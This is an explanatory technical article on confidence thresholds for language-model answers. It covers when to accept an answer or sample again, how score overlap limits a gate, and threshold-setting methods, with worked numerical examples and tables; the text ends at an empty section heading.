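# Confidence thresholds when right and wrong answers get similar scores: accepting an answer and deciding to sample again

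## What a confidence gate does, and the two decisions it combines

A confidence gate is a rule that accepts an AI system's output if its confidence score reaches a threshold. The score should rise with the chance that the output is correct. If the score falls short, the system may pass the question to a person, decline to answer, or have the same model try again. Developers use gates because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and people cannot check every answer. A gate works poorly when correct and incorrect answers receive similar scores, because it has only the score to tell them apart.

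Suppose someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened. The model answers 1871, and the system gives that answer a score of 0.55. The threshold is 0.7, so the gate rejects the answer and the system resamples, meaning it asks the same model the same question again. Language models usually pick each token (a word or a piece of a word) partly at random, so the second answer can differ from the first. This time the model answers 1869, which is correct. That answer scores 0.82, so the user sees it. If it had also scored below 0.7, the system would have resampled again, up to a limit set by its developer.

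The story ends well because the wrong answer got a low score and because the model could produce a better answer. A gate that resamples relies on both of these separate facts.

### Where the score comes from

The confidence scores that take the least computation come from the probabilities a language model assigns to each token as it writes. The average token log-probability is the mean of the logarithms of those probabilities. It is zero when every token has probability 1 and grows more negative as the tokens become less likely. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) computes perplexity as the exponential of the negative of that average, so an average log-probability of −0.2 gives a perplexity of about 1.22. Low perplexity means high confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses "perplexity" for the negative average without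 the exponential. Both versions rank answers in the same order, but a threshold from one paper may make no sense in another.

The choice of tokens to average over can considerably affect how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small model write its answers in a fixed format with several fields. They measured the score by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaging over the answer field alone gave an AUROC of 0.80, while averaging over everything the model wrote, including the formatting, gave 0.64.

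Stated confidence is simpler because the system just asks the model for it. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical prompt as "On a scale from 0% to 100%, how certain are you?" In a close variant, a separate model call grades the answer.

Measuring agreement between samples takes more work because the system has to draw several answers to the question and count how many match. If seven of ten draws give 1869, that answer has an agreement of 0.7. Nan and colleagues draw ten answers per question and summarise the spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all ten agree and rises as the answers vary more. A system that uses this kind of score has already drawn extra answers before it applies the gate.

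A trained correctness predictor learns from graded answers. Alves and Vermeersch's is a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters that uses the model's internal state at the last token of the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Each of these types has many versions. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* compares 27 methods: 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement and four use stated confidence.

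Whichever score a gate uses, the score only has to rank answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) make no stronger assumption in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, where they accept a prediction when its score is at or above a threshold. If scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring both the scores and the threshold doesn't change which answers the gate accepts. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers that score 0.7 are right 70% of the time, but a poorly calibrated score can still rank answers well.

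### What the gate did and what was true

Every answer that passes through a gate has two labels, accepted or rejected and correct or incorrect. The system's log already records whether an answer was accepted, but someone has to grade the answer to determine whether it was correct. Rejected answers shouldn't be counted as wrong without grading, because some of them may be correct.

Take 100 first answers to 100 different questions, with invented numbers and the threshold of 0.7 from the Suez example.

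| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (score of 0.7 or more) | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Rejected (score below 0.7) | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the gate accepts, here 45 of 60, or 75%. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, 20 of 40, or 50%. Coverage is the share of all answers that it accepts, 65%. Selective accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 45 of 65, or about 69%. This gate rejects 35 answers, 15 of them correct, and raises accuracy from 60% among all answers to 69% among those it accepts.

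Alves and Vermeersch call selective accuracy "precision" and the true acceptance rate "recall". *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) uses the selective error rate, which is one minus selective accuracy, or 31% in the table.

Real gates can reject more right answers than wrong ones, so a rejection does not mean that an answer is wrong. Alves and Vermeersch set their trained predictor, the best of the scores they compared, to reach 95% accuracy on accepted answers. It accepted 62.1% of a validation set of 10,705 and sent the rest to human review, where 57% of the answers were correct. The model had answered 81% of the questions correctly, and a strict threshold applied to mostly correct answers will reject many correct ones. The figures come from one two-billion-parameter model and almost entirely from one reading-comprehension dataset, so the exact split will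 probably differ in other systems.

### Accepting an answer

The theory of when to accept an answer is much older than language models. Chow (1957) sought the best character-recognition system by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and reject probabilities. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and analysed the trade-off between coverage and the error rate on accepted cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the idea to deep neural networks with a method that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with high probability. On the image benchmark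 ImageNet, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time, while accepting almost 60% of the test images.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) restates Chow's rule for current systems. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and λ for refusing to answer, where λ is less than one half. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for returning it is 1 − *p*. The system should therefore return the answer when 1 − *p* is no greater than λ, or equivalently when *p* is at least 1 − λ. With λ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. The rule requires only a calibrated probability for the current answer, because the penalty for refusing is the same for every question.

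### Deciding to draw another

Resampling has no such fixed penalty, because its value depends on what the model would produce next. In the older setting, a rejected case usually goes somewhere else. Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, suggests a more complex model with additional data, or a human analyst. A gate that resamples instead sends the question back to the model that just produced the doubtful answer.

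If the model in the Suez Canal example had learned almost nothing about the canal in training, its answers would scatter across the nineteenth century, and 1869 would come up once in twenty draws. Each answer would get a low score, and the system would be right to distrust an answer of 1871. But a new draw would also be wrong nineteen times in twenty, so drawing again would cost money and probably not help.

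When the same model is asked for 47 × 86, it gets the correct product, 4,042, in fourteen draws out of twenty, but this time it made a carrying error. Suppose this answer has the same low score as the Suez answer, and answers like it are also right only once in twenty. A new draw would then raise the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 70%. Because the two answers have the same score and the same chance of being right, any threshold accepts both or rejects both, even though only the multiplication question is worth another draw.

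Lin and colleagues write the missing quantity as an intervention advantage:

A(*i*, *h*) = E[U | do *i*, *h*] − E[U | continue, *h*]

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, *i* is the intervention (a new draw, in this example), U is the value of the final outcome (in this example, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise), and E is the average over what might happen. The advantage of a new draw is then 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 for the canal and 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 for the multiplication, and the system should redraw when the advantage exceeds the cost of the draw. Chow's rule is the special case in which the only intervention is to abstain for a fixed payoff. The advantage then rises steadily with the risk of error, so a threshold on risk is enough.

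The formula follows *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which also shows that better calibration does not close the gap. A strictly increasing rescaling of the score leaves the available threshold rules the same, so it cannot separate the canal from the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replaying agents' runs up to a given point and executing different actions from the same state. On ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores, they trained the same type of estimator on the same inputs to predict the value of intervening instead of failure. Regret, the value lost through worse choices, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, so a plain risk score may work nearly as well for some tasks.

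Whether another draw will help depends largely on why the score is low. Nan and colleagues use the question "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden held the office until July of that year, when Arthur Meighen took over, so a model's draws split between two defensible answers, and further draws will keep splitting. When Nan and colleagues clarified questions they had diagnosed as ambiguous, the disagreement between draws dropped sharply. Clarification had little effect on questions where the model lacked the knowledge. Lin and colleagues likewise match ambiguity with a request for clarification, and missing knowledge with retrieval (looking the fact up) or deferral to somebody else. Resampling from an unchanged model suits errors like the slipped carry, where the model is usually right but this draw went wrong.

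Sampling again can also lower accuracy. In the table above, the gate rejected 15 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones. Suppose the system replaces each of these 35 with one fresh draw and returns the new answers without checking them. If a quarter of the incorrect answers become correct and 60% of the correct ones become incorrect, the system gains 5 correct answers and loses 9. It finishes with 56 correct answers out of 100, compared with 60 if it had no gate.

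*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this calculation. Let *p* be the share of cases that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention recovers, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. The intervention changes the success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so it helps only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). With *r* = 25% and *d* = 60%, the break-even point is about 71%, and *p* among the 35 rejected answers is below it, at 57%.

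The experiments concern agents that work through many steps. A small critic model predicted whether a run would fail, and in one version of the set-up, a warning from the critic undid the agent's latest action and made it try again. This is similar to redrawing a whole answer, but the recovery and disruption rates may not carry over. The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94, far better than many of the scores used in confidence gates. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing and retrying left the success rate of GLM-4.7 at 70.3% and lowered that of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. On ALFWorld, where most runs failed, a pilot with Qwen-3-8B favored intervention, because the failure rate was about 89% and the break-even point was about 82%. In the full run of 202 tasks, the best variant, which added a warning message without undoing the action,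 raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

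## The mathematics of overlap and of a threshold just above the rejected scores

A gate rejects correct answers when some of them score lower than some incorrect ones. How many it rejects depends on how the two groups of scores are distributed. The simplest useful model gives each group a bell curve (a normal distribution) of the same width, with the curve for correct answers further to the right. Let *d* be the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures a curve's width, and about two thirds of a group's scores fall within one standard deviation of its mean.

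Suppose the model answers 60% of its questions correctly. Correct answers score 0.80 on average, incorrect answers score 0.72, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.08. The means are then one standard deviation apart, so *d* = 1. Bell curves have no upper limit, so 0.6% of the correct answers score above 1, which is too few to matter.

### AUROC and overlap

Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and subtract the incorrect score from the correct one. In units of the standard deviation, the difference is *d* on average. The variances of two independent scores add, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

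AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *d* = 1, AUROC is Φ(0.707), or 0.76. This calculation uses a special case of a formula that Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give for two bell curves of any widths. They suggest calling a score's predictive strength "substantial" when its AUROC is between 0.75 and 0.85.

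Overlap is the area that lies under both curves at once. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* defines it as the integral of whichever curve is lower at each point. Two curves of equal width cross halfway between their means, here at 0.76. Below the crossing, the lower curve is the one for correct answers, and its left tail has area Φ(−*d*/2). Above the crossing, the right tail of the incorrect curve has the same area. The total, which Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, also give, is:

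overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2)

With *d* = 1, the overlap is 62%, so a score can have "substantial" predictive strength while its two curves share most of their area. Even at *d* = 2, where AUROC is 0.92, the overlap is 32%. Vasudev and colleagues' critic model has an AUROC of 0.94, which would mean an overlap of about 27% if its scores followed two such curves.

For any gate based on the score, the true acceptance rate can exceed the false acceptance rate by at most one minus the overlap, which is 38 percentage points in the example. A threshold where the two score distributions cross reaches that limit, accepting 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones.

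### Moving the threshold

With both curves and the base accuracy of 60%, every other rate follows from the threshold.

| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Share of rejected answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | – |
| 0.72 (mean of incorrect scores) | 84% | 50% | 70% | 72% | 32% |
| 0.76 (midpoint) | 69% | 31% | 54% | 77% | 40% |
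| 0.80 (mean of correct scores) | 50% | 16% | 36% | 83% | 47% |
| 0.852 (95th percentile of incorrect scores) | 26% | 5% | 18% | 89% | 54% |
| 0.906 (99th percentile of incorrect scores) | 9% | 1% | 6% | 93% | 58% |

With a threshold of 0.906, the gate accepts 55 correct and 4 incorrect answers out of 1,000, so its selective accuracy, which counts only accepted answers, is high. It rejects the other 545 correct answers along with 396 incorrect ones. A rejection is almost no evidence that an answer is wrong, because 58% of the rejected answers are correct, compared with 60% of all answers.

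To choose between these thresholds, a developer needs to know how likely an answer is to be correct at each score. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the correct curve at that score divided by the height of the incorrect curve. For two curves of equal width, the ratio at score *s* is exp(*d*(*s* − *m*)/σ), where *m* is the midpoint and σ is the standard deviation. In the example this is exp(12.5(*s* − 0.76)), which is 1 at the midpoint and about 6.2 at 0.906. Multiplying the ratio by the base odds of 60 to 40 gives the odds that an answer with that score is correct, which correspond to a probability of 60% at the midpoint and 90% at 0.906.

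Under Chow's rule, with the refusal penalty of 0.3 used earlier, an accepted answer must be at least 70% likely to be correct, which means a score of at least 0.795. If the questions became harder and base accuracy fell to 40%, the rule would require a score of 0.86, even if the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers stayed the same. A developer who looked only at rejected answers therefore could not tell that the threshold should change.

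### A threshold above the highest rejected score

The rejection band is the range of scores among the rejected answers in a log or calibration sample (a set of graded answers used to choose the threshold). One rule is to set the threshold just above the top of this band. If the highest-scoring wrong answer in the sample scored 0.90, a threshold of 0.91 would have stopped every wrong answer in the sample.

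The rule is circular if an earlier threshold on the same score produced the rejections. The highest rejected score then lies just below the old threshold, so the new threshold is almost the same. The calculations below assume the case most favorable to the rule, in which people graded the answers without seeing the scores and rejected exactly the incorrect ones.

If the sample contains *n* incorrect answers and one more comes from the same source, each of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new score therefore exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 4.8% after 20 incorrect answers, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. This holds for any distribution of scores without ties, but scores with few distinct values often tie.

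Those figures are averages over many possible samples, but a developer has only one. The false acceptance rate exceeds a ceiling α if all *n* sampled scores fall below the top α of the incorrect curve. The probability of this is (1 − α)^*n*, a special case of the formula in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) for a threshold at any ranked score. With 20 sampled incorrect answers, the gate has a 36% chance of accepting more than 5% of future incorrect answers and a 12% chance of accepting more than 10%.

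A larger sample makes this less likely, but it also raises the threshold. The expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve "appears to have no known closed form for general *n*" (*A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, 2019), but numerical integration gives 1.87 for 20 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. In the example, the resulting thresholds accept fewer and fewer correct answers.

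| Incorrect answers in the sample | Threshold at the expected maximum | Correct answers accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.869 | 19% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.921 | 7% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.979 | 1% | 0.8% |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, but as the developer grades more answers, the gate goes from accepting about one correct answer in five to about one in eighty. The maximum also has no upper limit. For large *n* it grows like √(2 log *n*), where log is the natural logarithm. That expression is too high at ordinary sample sizes, giving 3.03 for 100 draws when the exact value is 2.51. A correction term in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) lowers the estimate to 2.56.

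Chance affects the threshold as much as sample size does. Among samples of 20 incorrect answers, one in twenty has a maximum score below 0.807 and one in twenty has a maximum above 0.944. A threshold of 0.807 accepts 47% of correct answers, while a threshold of 0.944 accepts 4%. Two developers could therefore each grade 20 incorrect answers from the same system, follow the same rule, and build gates that accept very different shares of correct answers. A single grading mistake can have a similar effect. If a grader marks a correct answer with a score of 0.95 as wrong, the threshold moves to at least 0.95, where the gate accepts 3% of correct answers.

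Neyman–Pearson classification is a better way to use ranked scores. It caps one error rate, here the false acceptance rate, and minimizes the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) reports that the obvious method, picking the threshold that accepts exactly 5% of the sampled incorrect answers, fails to keep the true rate under a 5% cap. By Liu and colleagues' formula, a threshold that accepts five of 100 sampled incorrect answers has a 62% chance of exceeding a 5% false acceptance rate on future answers.

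The 2016 paper's alternative, the umbrella algorithm, picks the lowest sampled score that keeps the chance of exceeding the ceiling below a chosen limit δ. With a ceiling of 5% and a δ of 5%, it picks the second-highest score from 100 incorrect answers and the 39th-highest from 1,000. In the example, these thresholds accept about 13% and 22% of correct answers, respectively. The share approaches 26% as the sample grows, because the threshold settles at the 95th percentile of incorrect scores. Grading more answers therefore makes this gate less strict, but makes a gate at the highest incorrect score stricter.

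*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if a threshold at the highest score among the sampled incorrect answers cannot guarantee the error ceiling at the required confidence, no lower threshold can. The developer therefore needs a minimum number of incorrect answers, which *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) gives as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the ceiling and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, that is 59 incorrect answers for a ceiling of 5%, and 299 for a ceiling of 1%. With exactly 59 and a 5% ceiling, the umbrella algorithm must use the highest score as its threshold.

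A very high threshold can also make a gate reject almost everything. In *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on security proposes tokens to a larger model that is generating code. If the small model's confidence falls below the threshold, the larger model draws the token alone. Hu and colleagues measured how much the proposals improved the chance of working, secure code by comparing paired continuations from the same point in a program. With StarCoder-7B as the larger model, the benefit was highest at thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7. It was negative at 0.1 and zero above 0.9, where the gate almost never let a proposal through. These figures come from one pair of models, and the best range would probably differ elsewhere.

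### A threshold just above the typical rejected score

"Just above the rejected scores" can also mean just above their mean, or just above most of them. Either choice avoids the instability of the maximum. In the example, the standard error of the mean incorrect score falls from 0.018 with 20 scores to 0.0025 with 1,000.

Many answers have scores close to the threshold, so a small shift in scores changes many decisions. Take a threshold of 0.73, slightly above the mean incorrect score. It accepts 67% of all answers, including 45% of the incorrect ones. Suppose every score then drops by 0.02, perhaps because someone has reworded the prompt. This has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.75, and coverage falls to 58%. Out of 1,000 answers, 84 go from accepted to rejected even though their quality hasn't changed, and 45 of these are correct.

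A threshold of 0.80 lies above 84% of the incorrect scores, which can fairly be called "the bulk". The same drop in scores now moves 80 answers per 1,000 below the threshold, and about 59 of them are correct. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of incorrect scores, the drop moves only 23 answers per 1,000, but that is almost two fifths of the 59 per 1,000 that were accepted before. When the curves overlap, moving the threshold changes which answers a shift affects, but a shift does some harm wherever the threshold is.

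The mean of the rejected scores also has no special connection to the right decision. In the example, an answer that scores 0.73 is correct 51% of the time, so 0.73 would be a sensible threshold if refusing to answer were about half as bad as a wrong answer, but this is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. With the same two curves and a base accuracy of 80%, answers at 0.73 would be correct 73% of the time.

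### When incorrect scores have the heavier upper tail

So far, a stricter threshold has always raised selective accuracy, and its only drawback has been lost coverage. This depends on the two curves having equal widths. Suppose that incorrect answers still score 0.72 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.08. This could happen if some wrong answers were hesitant guesses and others were common misconceptions that the model repeats with high probability. AUROC falls only from 0.76 to 0.71, but a stricter threshold no longer always raises selective accuracy.

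| Threshold | Selective accuracy, equal widths | Selective accuracy, wider incorrect curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 0.72 | 72% | 72% |
| 0.76 | 77% | 74% |
| 0.81 | 84% | 75% |
| 0.88 | 91% | 72% |
| 0.96 | 96% | 60% |

With the wider curve, selective accuracy peaks at a threshold of about 0.81 and then declines. At 0.96, the gate rejects almost 98% of answers, and those it accepts are no more accurate than the answers of a system with no gate. At any higher threshold, accuracy is lower than with no gate.

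The reason is easiest to see at the threshold itself. Raising a threshold *t* by a tiny amount removes the answers that score almost exactly *t*. This improves accuracy only if those answers are worse than the ones that remain above the line. In terms of the likelihood ratio LR, selective accuracy rises at *t* when:

LR(*t*) < true acceptance rate at *t* / false acceptance rate at *t*

The right-hand side is the average likelihood ratio among the incorrect answers above the threshold. Base accuracy does not appear in the condition, so it affects how high selective accuracy is but not whether it rises or falls as the threshold increases. If the likelihood ratio never decreases as the score rises, a stricter threshold can never lower selective accuracy. When the two curves have equal widths, the ratio increases with the score throughout. When the incorrect curve is wider, the ratio rises to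 2.24 at a score of 0.864 and then falls, because the incorrect curve shrinks more slowly in the upper tail. If the correct curve were wider, the ratio would instead fall as the score rises among the lowest scores, where a strict threshold rejects every answer.

Gneiting and Vogel prove that three conditions are equivalent: the likelihood ratio never decreases with the score, the chance of being correct never decreases with the score, and the ROC curve is concave. The ROC curve plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate at every threshold, and it is concave if it never bends upwards. For two bell curves, these conditions hold only when the widths are equal, so the well-behaved example is a special case. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, observe that people generally describe ROC curves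 as concave but then use ones that are not. Small samples produce bumps in the curve even when the underlying ratio never decreases, so a bump alone does not prove that the upper tail is heavy.

The likelihood ratio also determines the best rule for accepting answers. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about choosing between two hypotheses, to the decision to accept or reject a prediction. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on the likelihood ratio accepts the fewest incorrect ones. When the ratio rises with the score, this is the same as a threshold on the score. When the ratio rises and then falls, the best rule accepts a middle band of scores and rejects the highest and lowest.

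In the wider-curve example, accepting only scores between 0.804 and 0.924 gives a selective accuracy of 76%, while a plain threshold that accepts the same share of correct answers gives 75%. The gain is small because an answer is never more than 77% likely to be correct at any score, so no rule that uses only this score can have a higher selective accuracy than that. Exceeding 77% would require a different score. Heng and Soh's score compares a new input's distance from the training examples that the model classified correctly with its distance from those it got wrong, so it uses both groups, while a rule based on the rejection band uses only one.

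When the curves have unequal widths, AUROC also no longer determines the overlap. If both curves had a mean of 0.76 and one were twice as wide as the other, AUROC would be exactly 0.5 while the overlap would be about 68%, not far from the 62% of the original example. Groups with similar means give an AUROC near 0.5 whatever their shapes, so *Arrow plot*, a paper on selecting genes, reports both measures. The formula 2Φ(−*d*/2) is also unreliable for estimating overlap when the widths differ. Perugini and colleagues simulated 2,000 pairs of samples in each of many conditions, and the formula's estimates were biased when one group's standard deviation was five times the other's.

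One group of questions can also have a heavy upper tail that doesn't show in the overall average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets where the models had learned misleading shortcuts. In one, chest tubes appeared in many X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung, so the model did badly on patients who had the fluid but no tube. As the threshold rose, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group fell on CelebA, a hair-colour task on photographs. On the X-rays and on a dataset of bird photographs, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell.

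Jones and colleagues explain the CelebA result with a single curve instead of two. They give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is correct and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. They prove that if the margins follow a symmetric curve from a fairly general family that includes the bell curve, a stricter threshold steadily raises accuracy when base accuracy is at least 50% and steadily lowers it otherwise. Base accuracy matters in this model because it determines where the curve is centred. If most answers are wrong, the centre is negative, and the most confident answers are mostly errors.

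Raising the threshold does not always reduce the share of served answers that are wrong, though developers sometimes assume it must. *Speculative Pre-Positioning* (Norgren, 2026) describes a system that prepares an answer before the user's request arrives and serves it if the model's top choice leads the second by a wide enough gap. The paper states that the share of served answers that are wrong never increases with the threshold, but its measurements at 128 decision points show no steady fall. The share stays between 12% and 17% as coverage drops from 100% to 86%. These results show how little a gate may gain from a stricter threshold, but they are weak evidence of a heavy tail. At the default threshold, 16 of the 121 served answers were wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 8% to 20%, which is wider than the whole range of the measurements.

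Accuracy among accepted answers can fall as the threshold rises, and this affects how a developer can guarantee it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) covers methods that turn calibration data into guarantees without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Its simpler methods cannot control this selective accuracy because they require a quantity that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. For selective accuracy, it describes a method that computes a cautious upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers at each candidate threshold, then uses those limits to choose a threshold that meets the target with high probability. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives a bound on selective accuracy from the stability of the procedure that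 picks the threshold. A developer can estimate that stability by repeatedly resampling the calibration data. Both methods need graded answers that the gate would accept as well as ones it would reject, so the scores of rejected answers alone are not enough.

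## The mathematics of sampling again after a low score

In the two-curve example, a gate with a threshold of 0.906 accepts only 6% of answers. Stopping after a rejection would leave 94% of questions unanswered, so a developer who wants a strict threshold will usually want the model to try again. The system can keep sampling until an answer passes the gate, or it can replace a low-scored answer once and return the new one without checking its score. A threshold that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for the other.

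### Drawing until an answer passes

Take a single question that the model answers correctly with probability *p* on each draw. The gate accepts a correct answer with probability *t*, the true acceptance rate, and an incorrect answer with probability *f*, the false acceptance rate. A draw therefore passes as a correct answer with probability *pt* and as an incorrect one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. After a rejection the system draws again and faces the same probabilities, so:

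accuracy of the returned answer = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

average number of draws = 1 / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives both formulas for a fixed question and independent draws. The accuracy formula is easier to use as odds. Passing the gate multiplies the odds of a correct answer, *p* to 1 − *p*, by *t*/*f*. The midpoint gate from the two-curve example has *t* = 0.69 and *f* = 0.31, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The gate at the 99th percentile of incorrect scores has *t* = 0.092 and *f* = 0.01, so it multiplies the odds by 9.2. The table applies the two gates to an easy question, with *p* = 0.9, and a hard one, with *p* = 0.1.

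| Question | Gate | Accuracy of one draw | Accuracy of the returned answer | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Midpoint | 90% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Easy | Strict | 90% | 99% | 12 |
| Hard | Midpoint | 10% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Hard | Strict | 10% | 51% | 55 |

On the hard question, four out of five answers that pass the midpoint gate are wrong. The strict gate lowers that share to almost half, but it needs about 55 draws to return an answer.

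If *t* = *f* on a question, the gate multiplies the odds by 1, so the returned answer is correct with probability *p*, as it would be without the gate. The system still needs 1/*f* draws on average, so a threshold that accepts 1% of both correct and incorrect answers takes an average of 100 draws without improving accuracy. When correct and incorrect answers to a question have the same distribution of scores, *t* equals *f* at every threshold, so no threshold makes the returned answer more likely to be correct.

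This can happen even when the score looks good over a whole set of questions. Suppose five questions in eight are easy and three are hard, which again gives a base accuracy of 60%, and the score is 0.9 for every answer to an easy question and 0.4 for every answer to a hard one. AUROC is then 0.89, because most correct answers come from easy questions and most incorrect ones from hard questions. But right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score, so it cannot help the system choose between draws. Real scores usually reflect both how hard the question is and whether the particular answer is right. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.79 for a model that judged fixes to real software issues when the answers to all issues were pooled, and 0.75 within a single issue.

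Pooling also makes selective accuracy a poor predictor of accuracy after resampling. With the same mix of easy and hard questions, the midpoint gate's selective accuracy is 77% on single draws, but accuracy falls to 67% if the system draws until an answer passes. In a single pass, the gate rejects most draws for hard questions, so few of the accepted answers come from them. If the system keeps drawing, every hard question eventually gets an accepted answer, which is usually wrong.

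Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define "verifier gain" as selective accuracy minus base accuracy and use it as the limit of what resampling can add. In the example, it would predict a gain of 17 points, while the actual gain is 7. The predicted and actual gains match when every question is equally hard. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of models, one answering and one judging, allowing up to ten attempts and keeping the last answer if none passed. Predicted and measured gains correlated more strongly at ten attempts than at three. A strong correlation means the measure can rank pairs, but the measure may still overstate each gain.

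The same experiments are relevant to confidence scores because the model that wrote an answer often scores it too. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer reasoning models already check their work while answering, so a second check finds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

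### Replacing a low-scored answer once

A single unchecked replacement needs a different calculation because the new answer never faces the gate. Let *g* be 1 when the gate asks for a replacement and 0 otherwise. Let Y₀ be 1 if the original answer is correct and Y₁ be 1 if the replacement is. The average change in accuracy is E[*g*(Y₁ − Y₀)], so only cases where a replacement turns wrong into right or right into wrong contribute. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, expands this into recoveries minus harms:

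change in accuracy = Pr(*g*){*er* − (1 − *e*)*h*}

Here Pr(*g*) is the share of answers the system replaces, and *e* is the share of those that were wrong. The recovery rate *r* is the share of replaced wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate *h* is the share of replaced right answers that become wrong. The expression in braces is the balance Vasudev and colleagues used for interventions on agents, and multiplying it by Pr(*g*) gives the effect on the whole system.

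With base accuracy of 60%, *r* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.2, the two gates give these results per 100 questions:

| | Midpoint gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers replaced | 46.2 | 94.1 |
| Wrong answers among them | 27.7 | 39.6 |
| Recoveries | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| Harms | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Change in correct answers | +4.6 | +1.0 |

The strict gate replaces twice as many answers as the looser one but gains less than a quarter as much. About three quarters of the 48 extra answers it replaces were already correct, so the extra replacements lose 3.6 points.

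If each replacement costs *c*, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct answer, replacement is worthwhile only when *er* − (1 − *e*)*h* > *c*. The left-hand side is about 0.10 for the midpoint gate and 0.01 for the strict one. At *c* = 0.02, the midpoint gate is still well worth using, but the strict gate costs more than it gains.

The condition also gives the best threshold. The system should replace an answer when its chance of being wrong is above (*h* + *c*)/(*r* + *h*). If *c* = 0, this value is 40%. In the example, that corresponds to a score threshold of 0.76, the midpoint. If *c* = 0.05, the value rises to 50% and the score threshold falls to about 0.73. These figures assume that *r* and *h* are the same at every score, which a developer would have to check.

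AUROC does not determine *r*, *h* or *c*. In Sethi's counterexample, the score identifies every wrong answer perfectly, but every replacement is also wrong. AUROC is 1 and *r* is 0, so sampling again uses more compute without changing accuracy.

### What a fresh draw from the same model can gain

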